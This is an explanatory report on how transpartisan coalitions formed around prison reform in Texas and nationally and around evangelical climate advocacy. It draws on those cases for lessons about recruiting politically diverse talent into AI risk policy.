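# Cross-Ideological Policy Coalitions, from Criminal Justice Reform to Biodefense, and Their Lessons for AI Risk Policy Talent

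## What is a cross-ideological coalition, and how does it differ from a bipartisan one?

A cross-ideological coalition is an alliance between people who disagree on most political issues but want the same thing on one. American politics has two main kinds. A bipartisan coalition grows outward from the political center, usually when party leaders or established experts work out a compromise. A transpartisan coalition joins committed people on the left and right who support the same policy for different ideological reasons, and centrist politicians are often the last to sign on.

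Prison reform is the best-known transpartisan success. Conservatives whose party had campaigned on long sentences joined liberals to rewrite state laws and then to pass the federal First Step Act in 2018. On climate, some conservatives have promoted clean technology, others have backed a carbon tax that pays its revenue back to households, and a group of evangelical leaders called for action on Christian grounds. These efforts have had mixed results. In biodefense, the protection of the country against biological attacks and outbreaks, a privately run commission of former officials from both parties is much closer to the bipartisan model.

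People who work on AI risk policy, meaning government policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, study these cases because a field that hired mainly from one political side can lose its access, and the other side's trust, within weeks of an election that changes control of Washington. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump campaigned on repealing it and did so on his first day back in office. *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), an essay by AI safety advocates who had been talking to Republican lawmakers, called for "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". Townhall's opinion piece *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025) counted Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis and the broadcaster Steve Bannon among the conservatives already on board, though the right is far from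 united, as the title of The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* suggests.

### From the center out, or from the edges in

For decades the bipartisan method was fairly standard. Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016), in *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, a comparison of four coalitions for the think tank New America, describe the steps: fund a community of experts and a body of research, win over established institutions, then use that credibility to gather centrists in Congress. This worked for environmental law up to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, but it relied on each party containing a wide range of views, and that range has narrowed. A legislator who backs a neutral-sounding compromise now has little to say when someone on his own side calls it a betrayal.

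Transpartisan coalitions avoid this by never asking their members to compromise on their beliefs. *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015) reports that liberals in prison reform objected to structural racism and to the disadvantages most offenders start with, while conservatives objected to an expensive and unaccountable government bureaucracy, and many believed that prisoners could find spiritual redemption. At a public event recounted in New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* (2015), David Dagan described this as a story about "true believers on each side".

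Dick Durbin, a liberal Democratic senator from Illinois, and Mike Lee, a conservative Republican senator from Utah, have introduced the Smarter Sentencing Act more than once. The bill would lower mandatory minimums, the shortest sentences a judge may impose, for certain federal drug crimes. The latest version would cut some ten-year minimums to five years and some five-year minimums to two, according to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, *Smarter Sentencing Act of 2026* (2026). In a statement on an earlier version, Durbin blamed mandatory minimums for much of the growth in the prison population and called the resulting sentences unfair (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Lee Introduce Smarter Sentencing Act*). Lee first cited the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and then the waste of tax dollars (Senate Judiciary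 Committee, *Durbin, Lee Introduce Bipartisan Criminal Justice Reform Bills*).

The two arguments overlap a little. Durbin also called the minimums fiscally irresponsible, and Lee wants judges to weigh each defendant's circumstances. Still, neither senator presents the bill as a concession he made in exchange for something else. In a bipartisan negotiation over the same law, a Republican leader might ask for ten years and a Democratic leader for two. They would settle on six, and each would have to explain the concession to disappointed supporters, which Lee does not have to do. The R Street Institute's *Durbin, Lee Introduce Smarter Sentencing Act* lists the groups that endorsed an earlier version, including Americans for Tax Reform, the evangelical ministry Prison Fellowship, and federal public defenders.

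The distinction is less clear in practice. Transpartisan allies still have to bargain over details. In *Unlikely Allies in Prison Reform*, Dagan and Teles warned liberals that they might have to accept electronic monitoring of offenders, and conservatives that they might have to spend much more on parole and rehabilitation. Neutral institutions also often host or fund the ideologues. Princeton SPIA's *Princeton's Udi Ofer is choreographing a rare consensus across partisan lines* (2025) reports that Ofer, a Princeton lecturer, led 14 groups from across the political aisle to approve shared principles for criminal justice reform in 2025. Either label would fit that effort, because its host is centrist and its participants are partisan.

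Agreement for different reasons can also break down if circumstances change, because those reasons may no longer support the same policy. Steven Teles raised this concern at the New America event in 2015, saying that rising crime in some cities and protests against the police could split the prison reformers again.

### Party cues and identity vouching

A conservative may come to hold a position that his movement regards as liberal partly because of party cues. A party cue is information about which party or political figure supports a policy, which other people then use to judge it. Hurlburt and Polimedio point out that when a labor union endorses a school reform, liberals learn that the reform is acceptable to liberals, and that praise from a Fox News host does the same for conservatives. Relying on cues makes some sense, because few people can work out for themselves whether a gun law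 reduces crime. Kahan and Braman argue in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006) that people instead defer to those who seem knowledgeable and share their values. Experiments have since tested how much such messengers change opinion.

In identity vouching, a trusted member of a political group deliberately uses this habit by assuring other members that they can hold a new position and still belong. The conversion of Grover Norquist, the anti-tax activist, is a good case because Dagan and Teles interviewed the people involved.

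1. An unorthodox idea appears. In the early 1990s the Republican position was that prison works, and in 1993 Norquist himself urged conservatives to campaign on crime now that the Cold War was over. The idea that the country imprisoned too many people belonged to the other side.
2. A trusted insider endorses it. David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union, thought conservatives had overreacted on crime, and nobody could mistake him for a liberal.
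3. The fear of disloyalty falls. Anyone who changes position on such an issue risks the name of "sell-out". With Keene already there, the idea was at least safe to discuss. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," Norquist recalled.
4. Adoption widens. Norquist could now vouch to people who trusted him, and each recruit made the next one easier. By 2010 the group had won over Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House, who had championed tough punishment while in Congress.

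In the third step, Keene secured only a hearing for the idea, not agreement. The person vouching for an idea also needs credibility with the audience. Charles Colson, the former Nixon aide who founded Prison Fellowship after serving time, held strictly orthodox views on abortion and most other matters that evangelicals cared about, so they could not dismiss him when he disagreed with them about prisons.

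The term comes from *Modeling Facts, Culture, and Cognition in the Gun Debate* (Braman, Kahan and Grimmelmann, 2005), which makes vouching the second of three steps. First, someone designs a policy that people with opposed values can each read as honoring their own. The paper's example is a French abortion law that required a woman to certify an emergency but let no official review her claim. Religious traditionalists saw respect for the sanctity of life in the certificate, and others saw respect for women's autonomy in the absence of review. Second, admired figures from each camp vouch for the policy. The third step comes only after these two, when people stop dismissing evidence on the grounds that it came from the other side.

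The paper illustrates the argument with computer simulations of 10,000 people in four cultural groups of 2,500. Each person holds a true or a false belief and gains by agreeing with neighbors in their own group, with twice the gain if the shared belief is true. When people copy only successful neighbors from their own group, 25 people with the true belief fail to convert a group that is otherwise wrong. When they can also copy successful neighbors from other groups, the true belief spreads. This is limited evidence for vouching, because the second simulation assumes that vouching has already made people willing to copy across groups. The first result also depends on the settings, since the true belief prevails without any copying across groups if 500 people hold it at the start instead of 25. Braman and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations illustrate their argument but do not prove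 it.

The field evidence also has problems. Heather Schoenfeld's 2016 review of Dagan and Teles's later book, *Prison Break*, in Washington Monthly found the account compelling but noted that they had interviewed mainly conservatives who had already changed their minds, while Senators Tom Cotton and Ted Cruz were trying to block a sentencing bill. Reason's review, *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, argued that the book explains how conservatives changed better than why. Prisons were expensive and often failed, and drug sentences were now falling on rural white communities that voted Republican. On this view, without such pressures, the same respected conservatives would have spoken out but changed little.

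Dagan and Teles concede much of this. Crime fell from the early 1990s, and public fear eventually fell too. Until then, reformers could not approach Republican politicians without asking them to give up a winning issue. Vouching probably explains who was able to use this opportunity better than it explains why the opportunity arose.

### Anchor groups

A powerful group can block a policy even when a well-placed person vouches for it. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman calls the most powerful of these "anchor groups", constituencies so important to a party that they can usually block policies they oppose. His examples, described in The Nation's *How to Take Over a Political Party*, are organized labor, which became central to the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right, which became central to the Republicans after the 1970s.

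An anchor group gives a party voters, volunteers and money. Politicians protect it because it can withhold that support, and the party's other groups protect it too. *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* (Dagan and Teles, 2015) compares this arrangement to collective security between countries. When a policy threatens one group's core interests, the others come to its aid because they expect the same in return. Gun owners, Christian conservatives and small business are all anchor groups in the Republican Party.

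Membership in a party coalition also carries duties. Bean and Teles (2015), in *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*, write that the Republican Party expects evangelicals to fit their beliefs to those of their partners and to discipline members of their own group whose dissent threatens a partner. Limits on carbon emissions threatened to impose large costs on other members of the coalition and conflicted with the belief in free markets that unites it. Prison reform did neither. Police and prosecutors fought much of it, but they were not a core Republican constituency like the oil and coal industries.

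For this reason, Dagan and Teles doubted that many other causes could repeat the prison reformers' success. They thought the method suited causes that limit the state, such as curbs on surveillance, and expected it to fail for policies that require more regulation or more taxes and spending. Much of AI risk policy requires more regulation. But Dagan and Teles based their judgment on a handful of cases, and regulation does not always hurt an anchor group.

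### The American machinery

Primaries give these groups much of their influence over politicians. Each party's voters choose its candidate in a primary before the general election, and turnout is usually low. Where one party dominates a state or district, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat, so a Republican in a safe seat has more to fear from a challenger on his right than from any Democrat. According to Hurlburt and Polimedio, power over members of Congress has shifted from committee chairs toward donors, ideological groups and, especially on the right, media figures, and members came to believe they could lose their seats if they crossed these networks. A respected conservative's endorsement gives a Republican worried about a primary some political cover.

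Much American policy starts in the states, where legislators often work part-time with few staff. State think tanks supply them with research and draft laws. The State Policy Network links the right-leaning think tanks, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators, circulates model bills from which busy members can learn the conservative position. ALEC promoted "three strikes" sentencing laws in the 1990s and later distributed bills to reduce prison populations.

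Congressional staff do much of the work that outsiders credit to members, including meeting advocates, reading research, drafting bills and advising on votes. Members hire their own staff, and on most committees the majority and the minority hire separately. Offices generally recruit from their own party's circles, so a policy field with no conservatives has hardly any candidates for Republican offices. Expertise was already scarce. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* described even the federal agencies that led Biden's AI order as short of staff who understood the technology, and congressional offices as no better off.

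Outside government, tax and election law determine what each type of organization may do. A charity, or 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, can research, educate and lobby a little, but it may not support or oppose candidates. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and most foundation money goes to charities. A social welfare organization, or 501(c)(4), may lobby for legislation without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. A political action committee (PAC) exists to influence elections. Ordinary PACs give limited sums to candidates, while "super PACs" can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Advocates for many causes run two or three of these types of organization side by side.

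Charities may study who holds power in each party and what those people fear, but many act as if the ban on campaigning forbids it. Policy experts and foundations told Hurlburt and Polimedio that their organizations were badly equipped for such analysis, and some regarded it as improper or even illegal. Supporters of the Common Core, a set of national school standards with initially broad Republican backing, did not foresee the conservative revolt against it, a failure one of them later called "very naïve".

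## How did a Texas think tank make prison reform a conservative cause?

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank in Austin, played a supporting part in the 2007 law that made Texas known for prison reform, but legislators and outside analysts did most of the work. The foundation contributed more afterwards by presenting the law to conservatives in other states as a conservative achievement. In December 2010 it turned that effort into a national campaign, Right on Crime.

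Texas was well placed to make prison reform a conservative cause because it was known for harsh punishment. It has executed more people since the 1970s than any other state, and it added more than 100,000 prison cells between 1987 and 2000. Adam Gelb of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation, told Dagan and Teles for *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012) that "there's just this instant, deep credibility on the crime issue for Texas."

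### A Republican majority and a vetoed bill

According to Dagan and Teles's 2015 study, the first steps came from the left, when a few activists at the American Civil Liberties Union of Texas began working with conservative legislators around 2000. The authorities in the town of Tulia had rounded up dozens of black residents on bogus charges, and the activists used the scandal to win some policing reforms, partly by citing the biblical ban on bearing false witness. One of the activists, Scott Henson, also became close to Ray Allen, a Republican representative, through their shared worries about surveillance after September 11.

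In 2003 Republicans took the majority in the Texas House and completed their control of state government. Henson's circle welcomed this, and argued in a strategy paper written after the election that Democrats avoided reform for fear of looking soft on crime, while Republican leaders could take that risk. Republican candidates also now had to distinguish themselves from one another, and criminal justice gave them a way to do it. Allen became chairman of the House Corrections Committee that year. He sponsored a bill to make basic drug possession a misdemeanor instead of a felony, and a compromise version passed.

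Jerry Madden, a Republican from Plano, succeeded him in 2005. Madden opposed abortion and gay marriage and knew little about prisons. He recalled Tom Craddick, the first Republican speaker in more than a century, telling him, "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much." Madden worked with his counterpart in the state Senate, John Whitmire, a Democrat who had helped direct the prison building of the 1990s. They concluded that the system was producing its own inmates, because too many people failed probation, the supervision that courts impose in place of prison, and too many released prisoners committed new crimes.

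Their first bill would have shortened the maximum length of probation, so that officers had fewer people to supervise and could concentrate on those most likely to reoffend. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing objections from prosecutors.

The foundation began working on criminal justice the same year. Tim Dunn, an oilman and Republican donor, had become interested in prisons through the radio broadcasts of Charles Colson, the founder of Prison Fellowship. Dunn's donation paid for a new post at the foundation, which went to Marc Levin, a lawyer. Levin took part in the Texas debates of 2005 and 2007, though Dagan and Teles judge that he contributed more through his later work in other states.

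### The 2007 package

By the next regular session, in 2007, the state's prisons were over capacity, and the Legislative Budget Board, whose staff forecast prison numbers for Texas lawmakers, expected the problem to grow. Accounts of the reform disagree about by how much, and the board's *Adult and Juvenile Correctional Population Projections* (2007) explains most of the disagreement. The board forecast that the number of prisoners would rise by 14,317, from 153,849 at the end of fiscal year 2007 to 168,166 at the end of fiscal year 2012. It also expected the prisons to be about 3,000 people over their preferred operating capacity by the end of fiscal year 2007, so the projected shortage in 2012 was 17,332 beds.

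The 2015 study by Dagan and Teles is therefore about right in putting the growth at 14,000 prisoners. *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, their later version in National Affairs, gives the growth as 17,000, which seems to be the shortage of beds instead. Their 2012 article puts that shortage at 17,700 beds, slightly above the board's January figure.

The state's crime rate fell 3.5 percent between 2004 and 2005, so rising crime did not account for the increase. Henson's blog, Grits for Breakfast, reported the contrast in *New LBB report predicts more incarceration despite dropping crime rates* (2007). The board's analysts attributed the growth mainly to courts sending more people directly to prison. Officials and practitioners told them that the system lacked treatment for addiction and mental illness, and that many offenders preferred prison to probation.

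The state prison agency asked for three new prisons. Madden and Whitmire proposed an alternative in two parts:

- a new version of the probation bill, which activists from left and right had reworked together at Madden's request;
- about $241 million for programs to keep people from returning to prison, including addiction treatment, halfway houses and short-term lockups, where people who broke minor probation rules could spend a brief spell instead of going back to prison.

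The Council of State Governments, a bipartisan association of state officials, provided the analysis behind the package. Perry accepted the package this time, which Madden and Whitmire partly credit to a meeting they had with him shortly before the session.

A year later, the board expected the prison population to grow by only about 2,100 through 2012. In the Texas Public Policy Foundation press release *Effective Justice Reforms Postpone Need for New Prisons*, Levin said the new figures confirmed his recommendations and put the cost of building and running the avoided prisons at $1.6 billion. The release gave four reasons for the lower forecast. Courts were convicting fewer new felons than expected, the parole rate had risen slightly, fewer people on parole or probation were being sent back to prison, and analysts expected the new programs to help. The package had little to do with the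 drop in convictions, and the new programs' effect was still a prediction.

By mid-2008 the official forecast showed the prison population dipping for the first time in decades before growing again, according to Grits for Breakfast's *LBB* (2008). In 2011 the state closed a prison, also for the first time in decades. So the increase that legislators feared in 2007 did not happen, but nobody can say how much of it the package prevented.

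### Why Texas Republicans agreed

Falling crime made reform safer for politicians, but it does not explain the timing, because crime had been falling since the early 1990s and Texas had kept adding prison cells through most of that decade.

Cost is a more serious rival explanation. Dagan and Teles reject the idea that a budget shortage forced the change, because Texas expected a large surplus in 2007 and the Great Recession was still a year away. But legislators may have had less to spend than that suggests. *The Social Construction of Policy Feedback* cites an October 2007 Dallas Morning News report that called an extra $1.5 billion "not exactly a surplus" because legislators had earmarked much of it. Even a real surplus would rule out only a budget emergency. Craddick objected to the price of new prisons, and a fiscal conservative can object to a $1.6 billion bill in a good year. Dagan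 and Teles reply that whether a prison costs too much depends on what people think it achieves, and that Texas had paid for prisons before. This is a fair point, but cost remains part of the explanation.

Secure Republican control fits the timing better. Once Republicans no longer needed the crime issue to beat Democrats, they had less reason to compete with one another to look tough on it, and they now had to pay for the prisons themselves. The journal article lists six Southern states that passed reforms between 2007 and 2014. Republicans held both legislative chambers in all six and the governorship in five. But the list leaves out failed attempts. A sentencing bill died in Republican-controlled Indiana in 2011, and Perry's first veto came two years after his party completed its takeover.

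Texas law also forced legislators to act in 2007. After a thirty-year lawsuit over prison conditions, the state restricted overcrowding. When prisons near capacity, corrections officials need certification from the attorney general and the governor before they can hold more people. Legislators could not let the prisons fill, as California did, so they had to choose between building more prisons and diverting people elsewhere. This legal limit would be among the hardest of the reform's conditions for advocates in another state to reproduce.

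Right on Crime cannot explain the 2007 vote because the campaign didn't begin until 2010. Conservatives vouching for the Texas reform to other conservatives did more to spread it than to produce it.

### From a Texas law to a national campaign

Levin first told the story to his peers at other think tanks. His foundation belonged to the State Policy Network, and for years he was the only full-time crime analyst at any of its member think tanks, so colleagues in other states called him when the subject came up. He spoke at the network's conference and traveled to Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina. Madden also traveled, talking to legislators from South Carolina to North Dakota. Eventually Levin decided to turn these efforts into a formal campaign.

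Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who ran Prison Fellowship's policy work, heard about the plan and offered Levin his contacts. Since the mid-2000s Nolan had held occasional lunches in Washington with conservatives who doubted the party's position on crime. He asked this group to endorse the campaign and then approached other well-known figures. David Keene, Grover Norquist and Newt Gingrich signed. Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, also signed. The political scientist John DiIulio, who had published "Let 'Em Rot" in the Wall Street Journal in 1994 and "2 Million Prisoners Are Enough" five years later, signed too.

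The signatories told Dagan and Teles that they were lending their reputations to give conservative politicians cover. Nolan's stated aim was "total legitimacy" for reform among conservatives.

Right on Crime launched on December 15, 2010, at the Washington headquarters of Norquist's organization, Americans for Tax Reform. Norquist, Keene, Nolan, Levin and Brooke Rollins, who led the Texas foundation, spoke at a round table for the press. Right on Crime counted about 45 journalists in the room and 38 people on the phone. That day Nolan appeared on the Christian Broadcasting Network, Norquist on Fox Business and Meese on Hugh Hewitt's radio show, so religious, business and talk-radio audiences each heard the message from someone they already knew.

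In the campaign's statement of principles, the signatories judge prisons by the tests conservatives apply to other government programs. They ask for performance measures, treat victims and taxpayers as the system's customers, and complain that corrections had become the second-fastest-growing part of state budgets, after Medicaid. They want families, charities and religious groups to help reform offenders, and they object to criminal laws that punish blameless conduct. They also say that prisons are necessary for dangerous people and career criminals.

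The statement doesn't commit its signatories to a particular sentence or to a target for the prison population, which must have made it easier to sign. It also doesn't mention race, although African Americans made up about 40 percent of the country's prisoners, three times their share of the population. Dagan and Teles called this imbalance the most glaring problem in American criminal justice and acknowledged that the new conservative critique had largely overlooked it.

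The list of signatories kept growing, and a later printed version has 62 names, including people from more than a dozen state think tanks. Rick Perry, who had vetoed the first probation bill as governor, signed before running for president in 2016, as did Jeb Bush.

These later signatures may explain why published accounts disagree about when the campaign began. Right on Crime once traced the movement to 2005, the year of Levin's appointment. It now says it was founded in 2007, the year of the Texas law, although Levin developed the idea for the campaign in 2010. The 2015 study by Dagan and Teles and the National Affairs version both date the statement of principles to 2012, but they also say the campaign launched in 2010, which the launch event confirms.

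### What made the advocates effective

Dagan and Teles put ideological credibility first. An advocate could earn it through years of service to the movement, vocal support for other conservative causes, or work at an institution such as the Heritage Foundation that helped define what conservatives believed. Levin was little known in 2005, so his employer's reputation probably mattered a good deal.

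A conversion story also helped, especially one from personal experience, because it gave listeners a reason for the change of mind other than money or pressure from liberals. Nolan had voted for prison construction in California, then served 25 months in federal prison after an FBI corruption sting. Many of his allies were friends he had made decades earlier in Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth group, and in Reagan's campaigns, so he could tell them his story and ask for small favors, such as a phone call or a written endorsement. Those favors often led to larger commitments. The leaders were also patient. They had taken up prison reform when it was deeply unpopular and they had nothing to gain from it.

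According to Dagan and Teles, none of the major figures was a specialist in criminal justice policy, though all of them took the time to learn it. They mainly decided which issues to raise, based on their emotional and political force, and how to describe them to other conservatives.

This finding describes Norquist, Gingrich and Madden well, but it fits Levin less well. He worked on crime full-time from 2005, and Dagan and Teles themselves called him the foundation's first "crime wonk". The famous figures also had specialists to draw on. Tony Fabelo, who led the analysis for the 2007 package, had been the state's expert until Perry eliminated his job in 2003. Without someone like Fabelo, a campaign of respected generalists would have had little to offer a legislator who asked what to do next.

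Another problem with using these traits as a recipe is that Dagan and Teles drew them from a campaign that succeeded. It is hard to know from that case how many credible, well-connected converts have tried the same thing on other issues and failed.

### The staff and the campaign since

The foundation later promoted Levin to vice president for criminal justice policy, and he is now chief policy counsel at the nonpartisan Council on Criminal Justice. Rollins went to work in the Trump White House and became secretary of agriculture in 2025, though her rise owed more to running the whole foundation than to her work on prisons. Derek Cohen, who succeeded Levin as director of Right on Crime, is now the foundation's chief policy and research officer, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Staff* page. Cohen was a specialist from the start, with a doctoral dissertation on the long-term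 costs and results of correctional programs. The post that one donor created in 2005 led to Levin's senior job in the wider field and helped train Cohen for his.

Brett Tolman, a former federal prosecutor, now runs the campaign, with Nikki Pressley as his deputy. About a dozen people on the foundation's staff list have Right on Crime titles, including directors for seven states.

Right on Crime's work in 2026 covers more than prison numbers. Early in the year it proposed amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, and welcomed a new law to help trafficking survivors. It also has three proposals for the Texas legislature that meets in January 2027. Prosecutors would have to show grand juries any evidence that favors the accused. The state insurance department would take over regulating bail bondsmen. A new statewide framework would deal with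 prosecutors who fail to pursue serious crimes, which the Texas Public Policy Foundation lists under "rogue prosecutors".

The first proposal limits the state's power, much as the 2010 statement did, but the third could send more people to prison. In August 2025 the campaign's Kentucky director argued against fines and fees that put poor people in jail. A month later, however, Tolman and Pressley wrote in the Houston Chronicle in favor of stricter bail, according to Right on Crime's list of publications. The campaign, like much of its party, has moved some way toward the law-and-order position since 2010.

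None of the three Texas proposals deals directly with prison growth, which has returned. As late as January 2017, *Texas Adult and Juvenile Correctional Population Projections* (2017) forecast a stable prison population through 2022, about 3.2 percent below capacity. The population fell from about 153,000 in 2007 to an average of 126,137 in fiscal year 2023, probably in part because the pandemic slowed courts and prison admissions. It then rose to 132,693 in 2024. The Legislative Budget Board's *Selected Fiscal and Policy Issues* (2025) forecast 147,835 for 2027 and reported that the prison agency had reopened 5,388 idle beds by October 2024.

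In September 2024, a state oversight commission warned that Texas would have more prisoners than available beds by the end of 2025, in prisons already dangerously short of guards (Clarke, *TDCJ to Run Out of Beds in 2025*). The Legislative Budget Board's *Adult Juvenile Correctional Population Projections* (2026) puts operating capacity at 144,657. If the earlier forecast for 2027 holds, the state will be about 3,200 beds short that year.

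The politics are less favorable this time. Before the 2016 election, Dagan and Teles warned in National Affairs that rising crime or Donald Trump's populism could undo conservatives' change of mind. In July 2026, *Career criminals roaming free is even a problem in deep-red Texas* (Faria, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, called for a national movement to roll back the past decade's reforms. Republican attack ads about crime returned in that autumn's campaigns, although *‘Willie Horton’ Is Back. Criminal Justice Reform Never Left* (Lartey, 2026) found that lawmakers of both parties were still passing reforms across the country.

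## Why did religious conservatives carry prison reform but not climate policy?

Several evangelical organizations that supported prison reform fought climate legislation in the same decade. The Southern Baptist Convention's policy office, Focus on the Family and the Family Research Council all joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a campaign against rape in prisons, so they were willing to work with liberals on at least that issue. But leaders of all three also tried to keep the country's main evangelical association from taking a stand on global warming. Carbon limits, unlike prison reform, threatened core Republican constituencies. The two campaigns also built very different kinds of support, and Lydia Bean and Steven Teles, who studied the climate effort, attribute much of its failure to that difference.

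### Churchgoers in prisons

Charles Colson became a Christian in 1973, pleaded guilty to Watergate-related charges and served seven months in prison. In 1976 he founded Prison Fellowship to involve churches in ministry to prisoners. In 1991 he added a daily radio commentary that more than 1,000 outlets eventually carried, according to Comment's *Charles W. Colson*.

Some of Colson's radio listeners gained experience of prisons through the ministry. Dagan and Teles write that it brought thousands of ordinary evangelicals into direct contact with convicted criminals. Volunteers saw the conditions inside for themselves and formed relationships with prisoners who didn't fit the political stereotype of the time, that criminals were incorrigible. The work also drew on evangelicals' existing belief that anyone can be redeemed. Tony Perkins, president of the Family Research Council, told Dagan and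 Teles in 2012 that prisoners are "still human beings, created in the image of God."

Dagan and Teles have no survey showing how many volunteers changed their minds about prison policy, and people who volunteer for prison ministry may already be unusually sympathetic. Still, by the 2000s Colson had thousands of fellow believers who knew the subject firsthand.

Pat Nolan turned this sympathy into legislation. Mutual friends had put him in touch with Colson during Nolan's own prison term. As head of the ministry's policy arm, Nolan handled the daily politics, and Colson occasionally made a personal appeal. David Keene said Nolan's lunches were meant to make reform "respectable" in the conservative movement and to restrain those who liked to exploit law and order.

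Members of this circle worked together on a series of bills. In the late 1990s they campaigned for prisoners' religious freedom, an easy cause for evangelicals to support. They campaigned against prison rape in the early 2000s, and for help for released prisoners a few years later. Some of the religious groups that endorsed these bills stayed in the coalition to support harder causes, such as narrowing the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine.

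### The prison rape law and the Second Chance Act

The Prison Rape Elimination Act had both liberal and conservative origins. According to City Limits, a 2001 Human Rights Watch report on the rape of male prisoners made the front page of the Sunday New York Times. Christianity Today's *Violated Felons* credits the legislation to Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, while Human Rights Watch's *Prison Rape* (2003) traces it to the group's researcher Joanne Mariner. Both accounts can be right, since Mariner could have supplied the evidence and Horowitz the proposal.

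Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican whom Colson had befriended, sponsored the House bill. The National Association of Evangelicals, the Southern Baptist Convention and the Christian Coalition supported it, and so did the NAACP. Congress passed the act unanimously in 2003. It offered states grants to prevent and punish prison rape, threatened to cut federal prison funding for states that failed to control it, and set up a commission to propose national standards.

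According to American University Washington College of Law's *Prison Rape Elimination Act*, liberal human rights organizations made political concessions to secure this unanimity, and the first version of the bill covered only the rape of men. A later version added sexual misconduct by staff, the more likely threat to women in custody, but still focused on men assaulted by other inmates. Dagan and Teles think the issue's long-term value to reformers was that it moved evangelicals and made prisons look bad.

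The coalition lasted beyond the vote. Just Detention International's *Christians, Human Rights Groups Join to End Prison Rape* reports that 35 organizations signed a joint letter urging Attorney General Eric Holder to act after he missed a June 2010 deadline for adopting the standards. Prison Fellowship's *Liberals, Conservatives Unite to Implore U.S. Attorney General* lists Focus on the Family, the Family Research Council, the Southern Baptist policy office and the policy arm of George Soros's Open Society network among the coalition's members.

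Soros's organization had already done much of the work on the Second Chance Act, which George W. Bush signed in 2008. The law funds programs that help released prisoners return to their communities. The organization's Washington office managed a coalition of left and right from the start, coordinating strategy and lobbying. It also helped broker a compromise in a dispute over funding for religious organizations that could have defeated the bill. The coalition had no public name, and each member could join or skip any initiative. That must have suited conservative groups, which could support the bill without appearing to join anything Soros funded.

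The Marshall Project's *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015) notes that some progressives suspected the conservatives mainly wanted to cut taxes and privatize prisons. Dagan and Teles found that Nolan's circle had moral, personal and ideological motives, and its members talked about savings because state officials would listen.

### Eighty-six signatures

Environmental foundations wanted evangelical support for climate policy too. In the mid-2000s they expected the next president to favor limits on carbon emissions, but they knew that some Democrats from coal states would vote no. The foundations needed Republican votes and, according to Bean and Teles, looked to business leaders and evangelicals to secure them.

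In the 1990s, an interfaith environmental partnership had Catholic, Jewish and mainline Protestant members but could find no natural evangelical one, so its founders invited sympathetic evangelicals to create the Evangelical Environmental Network. In 1996 the network helped defend the Endangered Species Act, which one of its founders called "the Noah's ark of our day". It won a great deal of press coverage, but it is unclear whether it changed any votes. Bean and Teles believe that activists and funders wrongly concluded from this that a few prominent evangelicals speaking up could be enough.

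Jim Ball, who took over the network in 2000, wanted it to work on climate change and knew this would be difficult. Evangelicals usually came to environmental causes through their own experience of nature, but the link between a person's car and a distant drought is much harder to see than a threatened species. Climate campaigners couldn't offer people a direct experience of the problem, as prison reformers could with a prison visit. Ball planned to persuade national evangelical institutions first and let the idea "trickle down" to congregations.

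His most valuable recruit was Richard Cizik, the Washington lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals, which represented more than 40 denominations. At a 2002 conference in Oxford, Cizik talked with John Houghton, a British climate scientist and fellow evangelical, and afterward described having a "conversion" on climate change.

Houghton had less success with Barrett Duke of the Southern Baptist policy office, who heard him speak in 2004. Duke recalled thinking, "Wait, because he's an evangelical I'm just supposed to believe him?" He took Houghton's books home and worked through them, then looked for other opinions and found skeptics. But his biggest objection was to the proposed remedy, which he thought would destroy millions of jobs and keep poor countries poor. A shared faith had won Houghton a hearing, just as Keene had won one for prison reform, but Duke still judged the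 policy by its expected effects.

The network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative in Washington on February 8, 2006, with a statement signed by 86 leaders. They included the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges and Rick Warren, the pastor and best-selling author, according to a New York Times report that Resilience reprinted as *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006). The signers called for federal limits on carbon dioxide through a market mechanism such as cap and trade, in which the government caps total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

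Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) reports that a $500,000 grant from the interfaith partnership paid for the advertising, and that the Hewlett Foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Pew Charitable Trusts also contributed. Pew was also a major funder of conservative prison reformers, so secular foundation money alone can't explain why prison reform succeeded and climate policy didn't.

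### The counterattack

The opposition had organized before the launch. In the fall of 2005, Calvin Beisner, a theologian who had criticized left-leaning evangelicals since the 1980s, set up the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance (later the Cornwall Alliance) with help from a conservative group that fought environmental regulation. In January 2006, 22 evangelical leaders wrote to the National Association of Evangelicals that "global warming is not a consensus issue" and asked it to take no position. The signers included Colson, James Dobson of Focus on the Family and Richard Land, who ran the Southern Baptist policy office. The alliance also telephoned leaders of the association's member denominations.

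Cizik had helped persuade others to sign the climate statement, but he withdrew his own name. He told Christianity Today that he wanted to show "an accommodating spirit" toward people who did not yet accept the science. Bean and Teles, who interviewed him, describe the withdrawal as a response to the letter. Ted Haggard, then the association's president, had also favored action on climate, but he withheld his signature because he thought it would look like an endorsement by the whole association.

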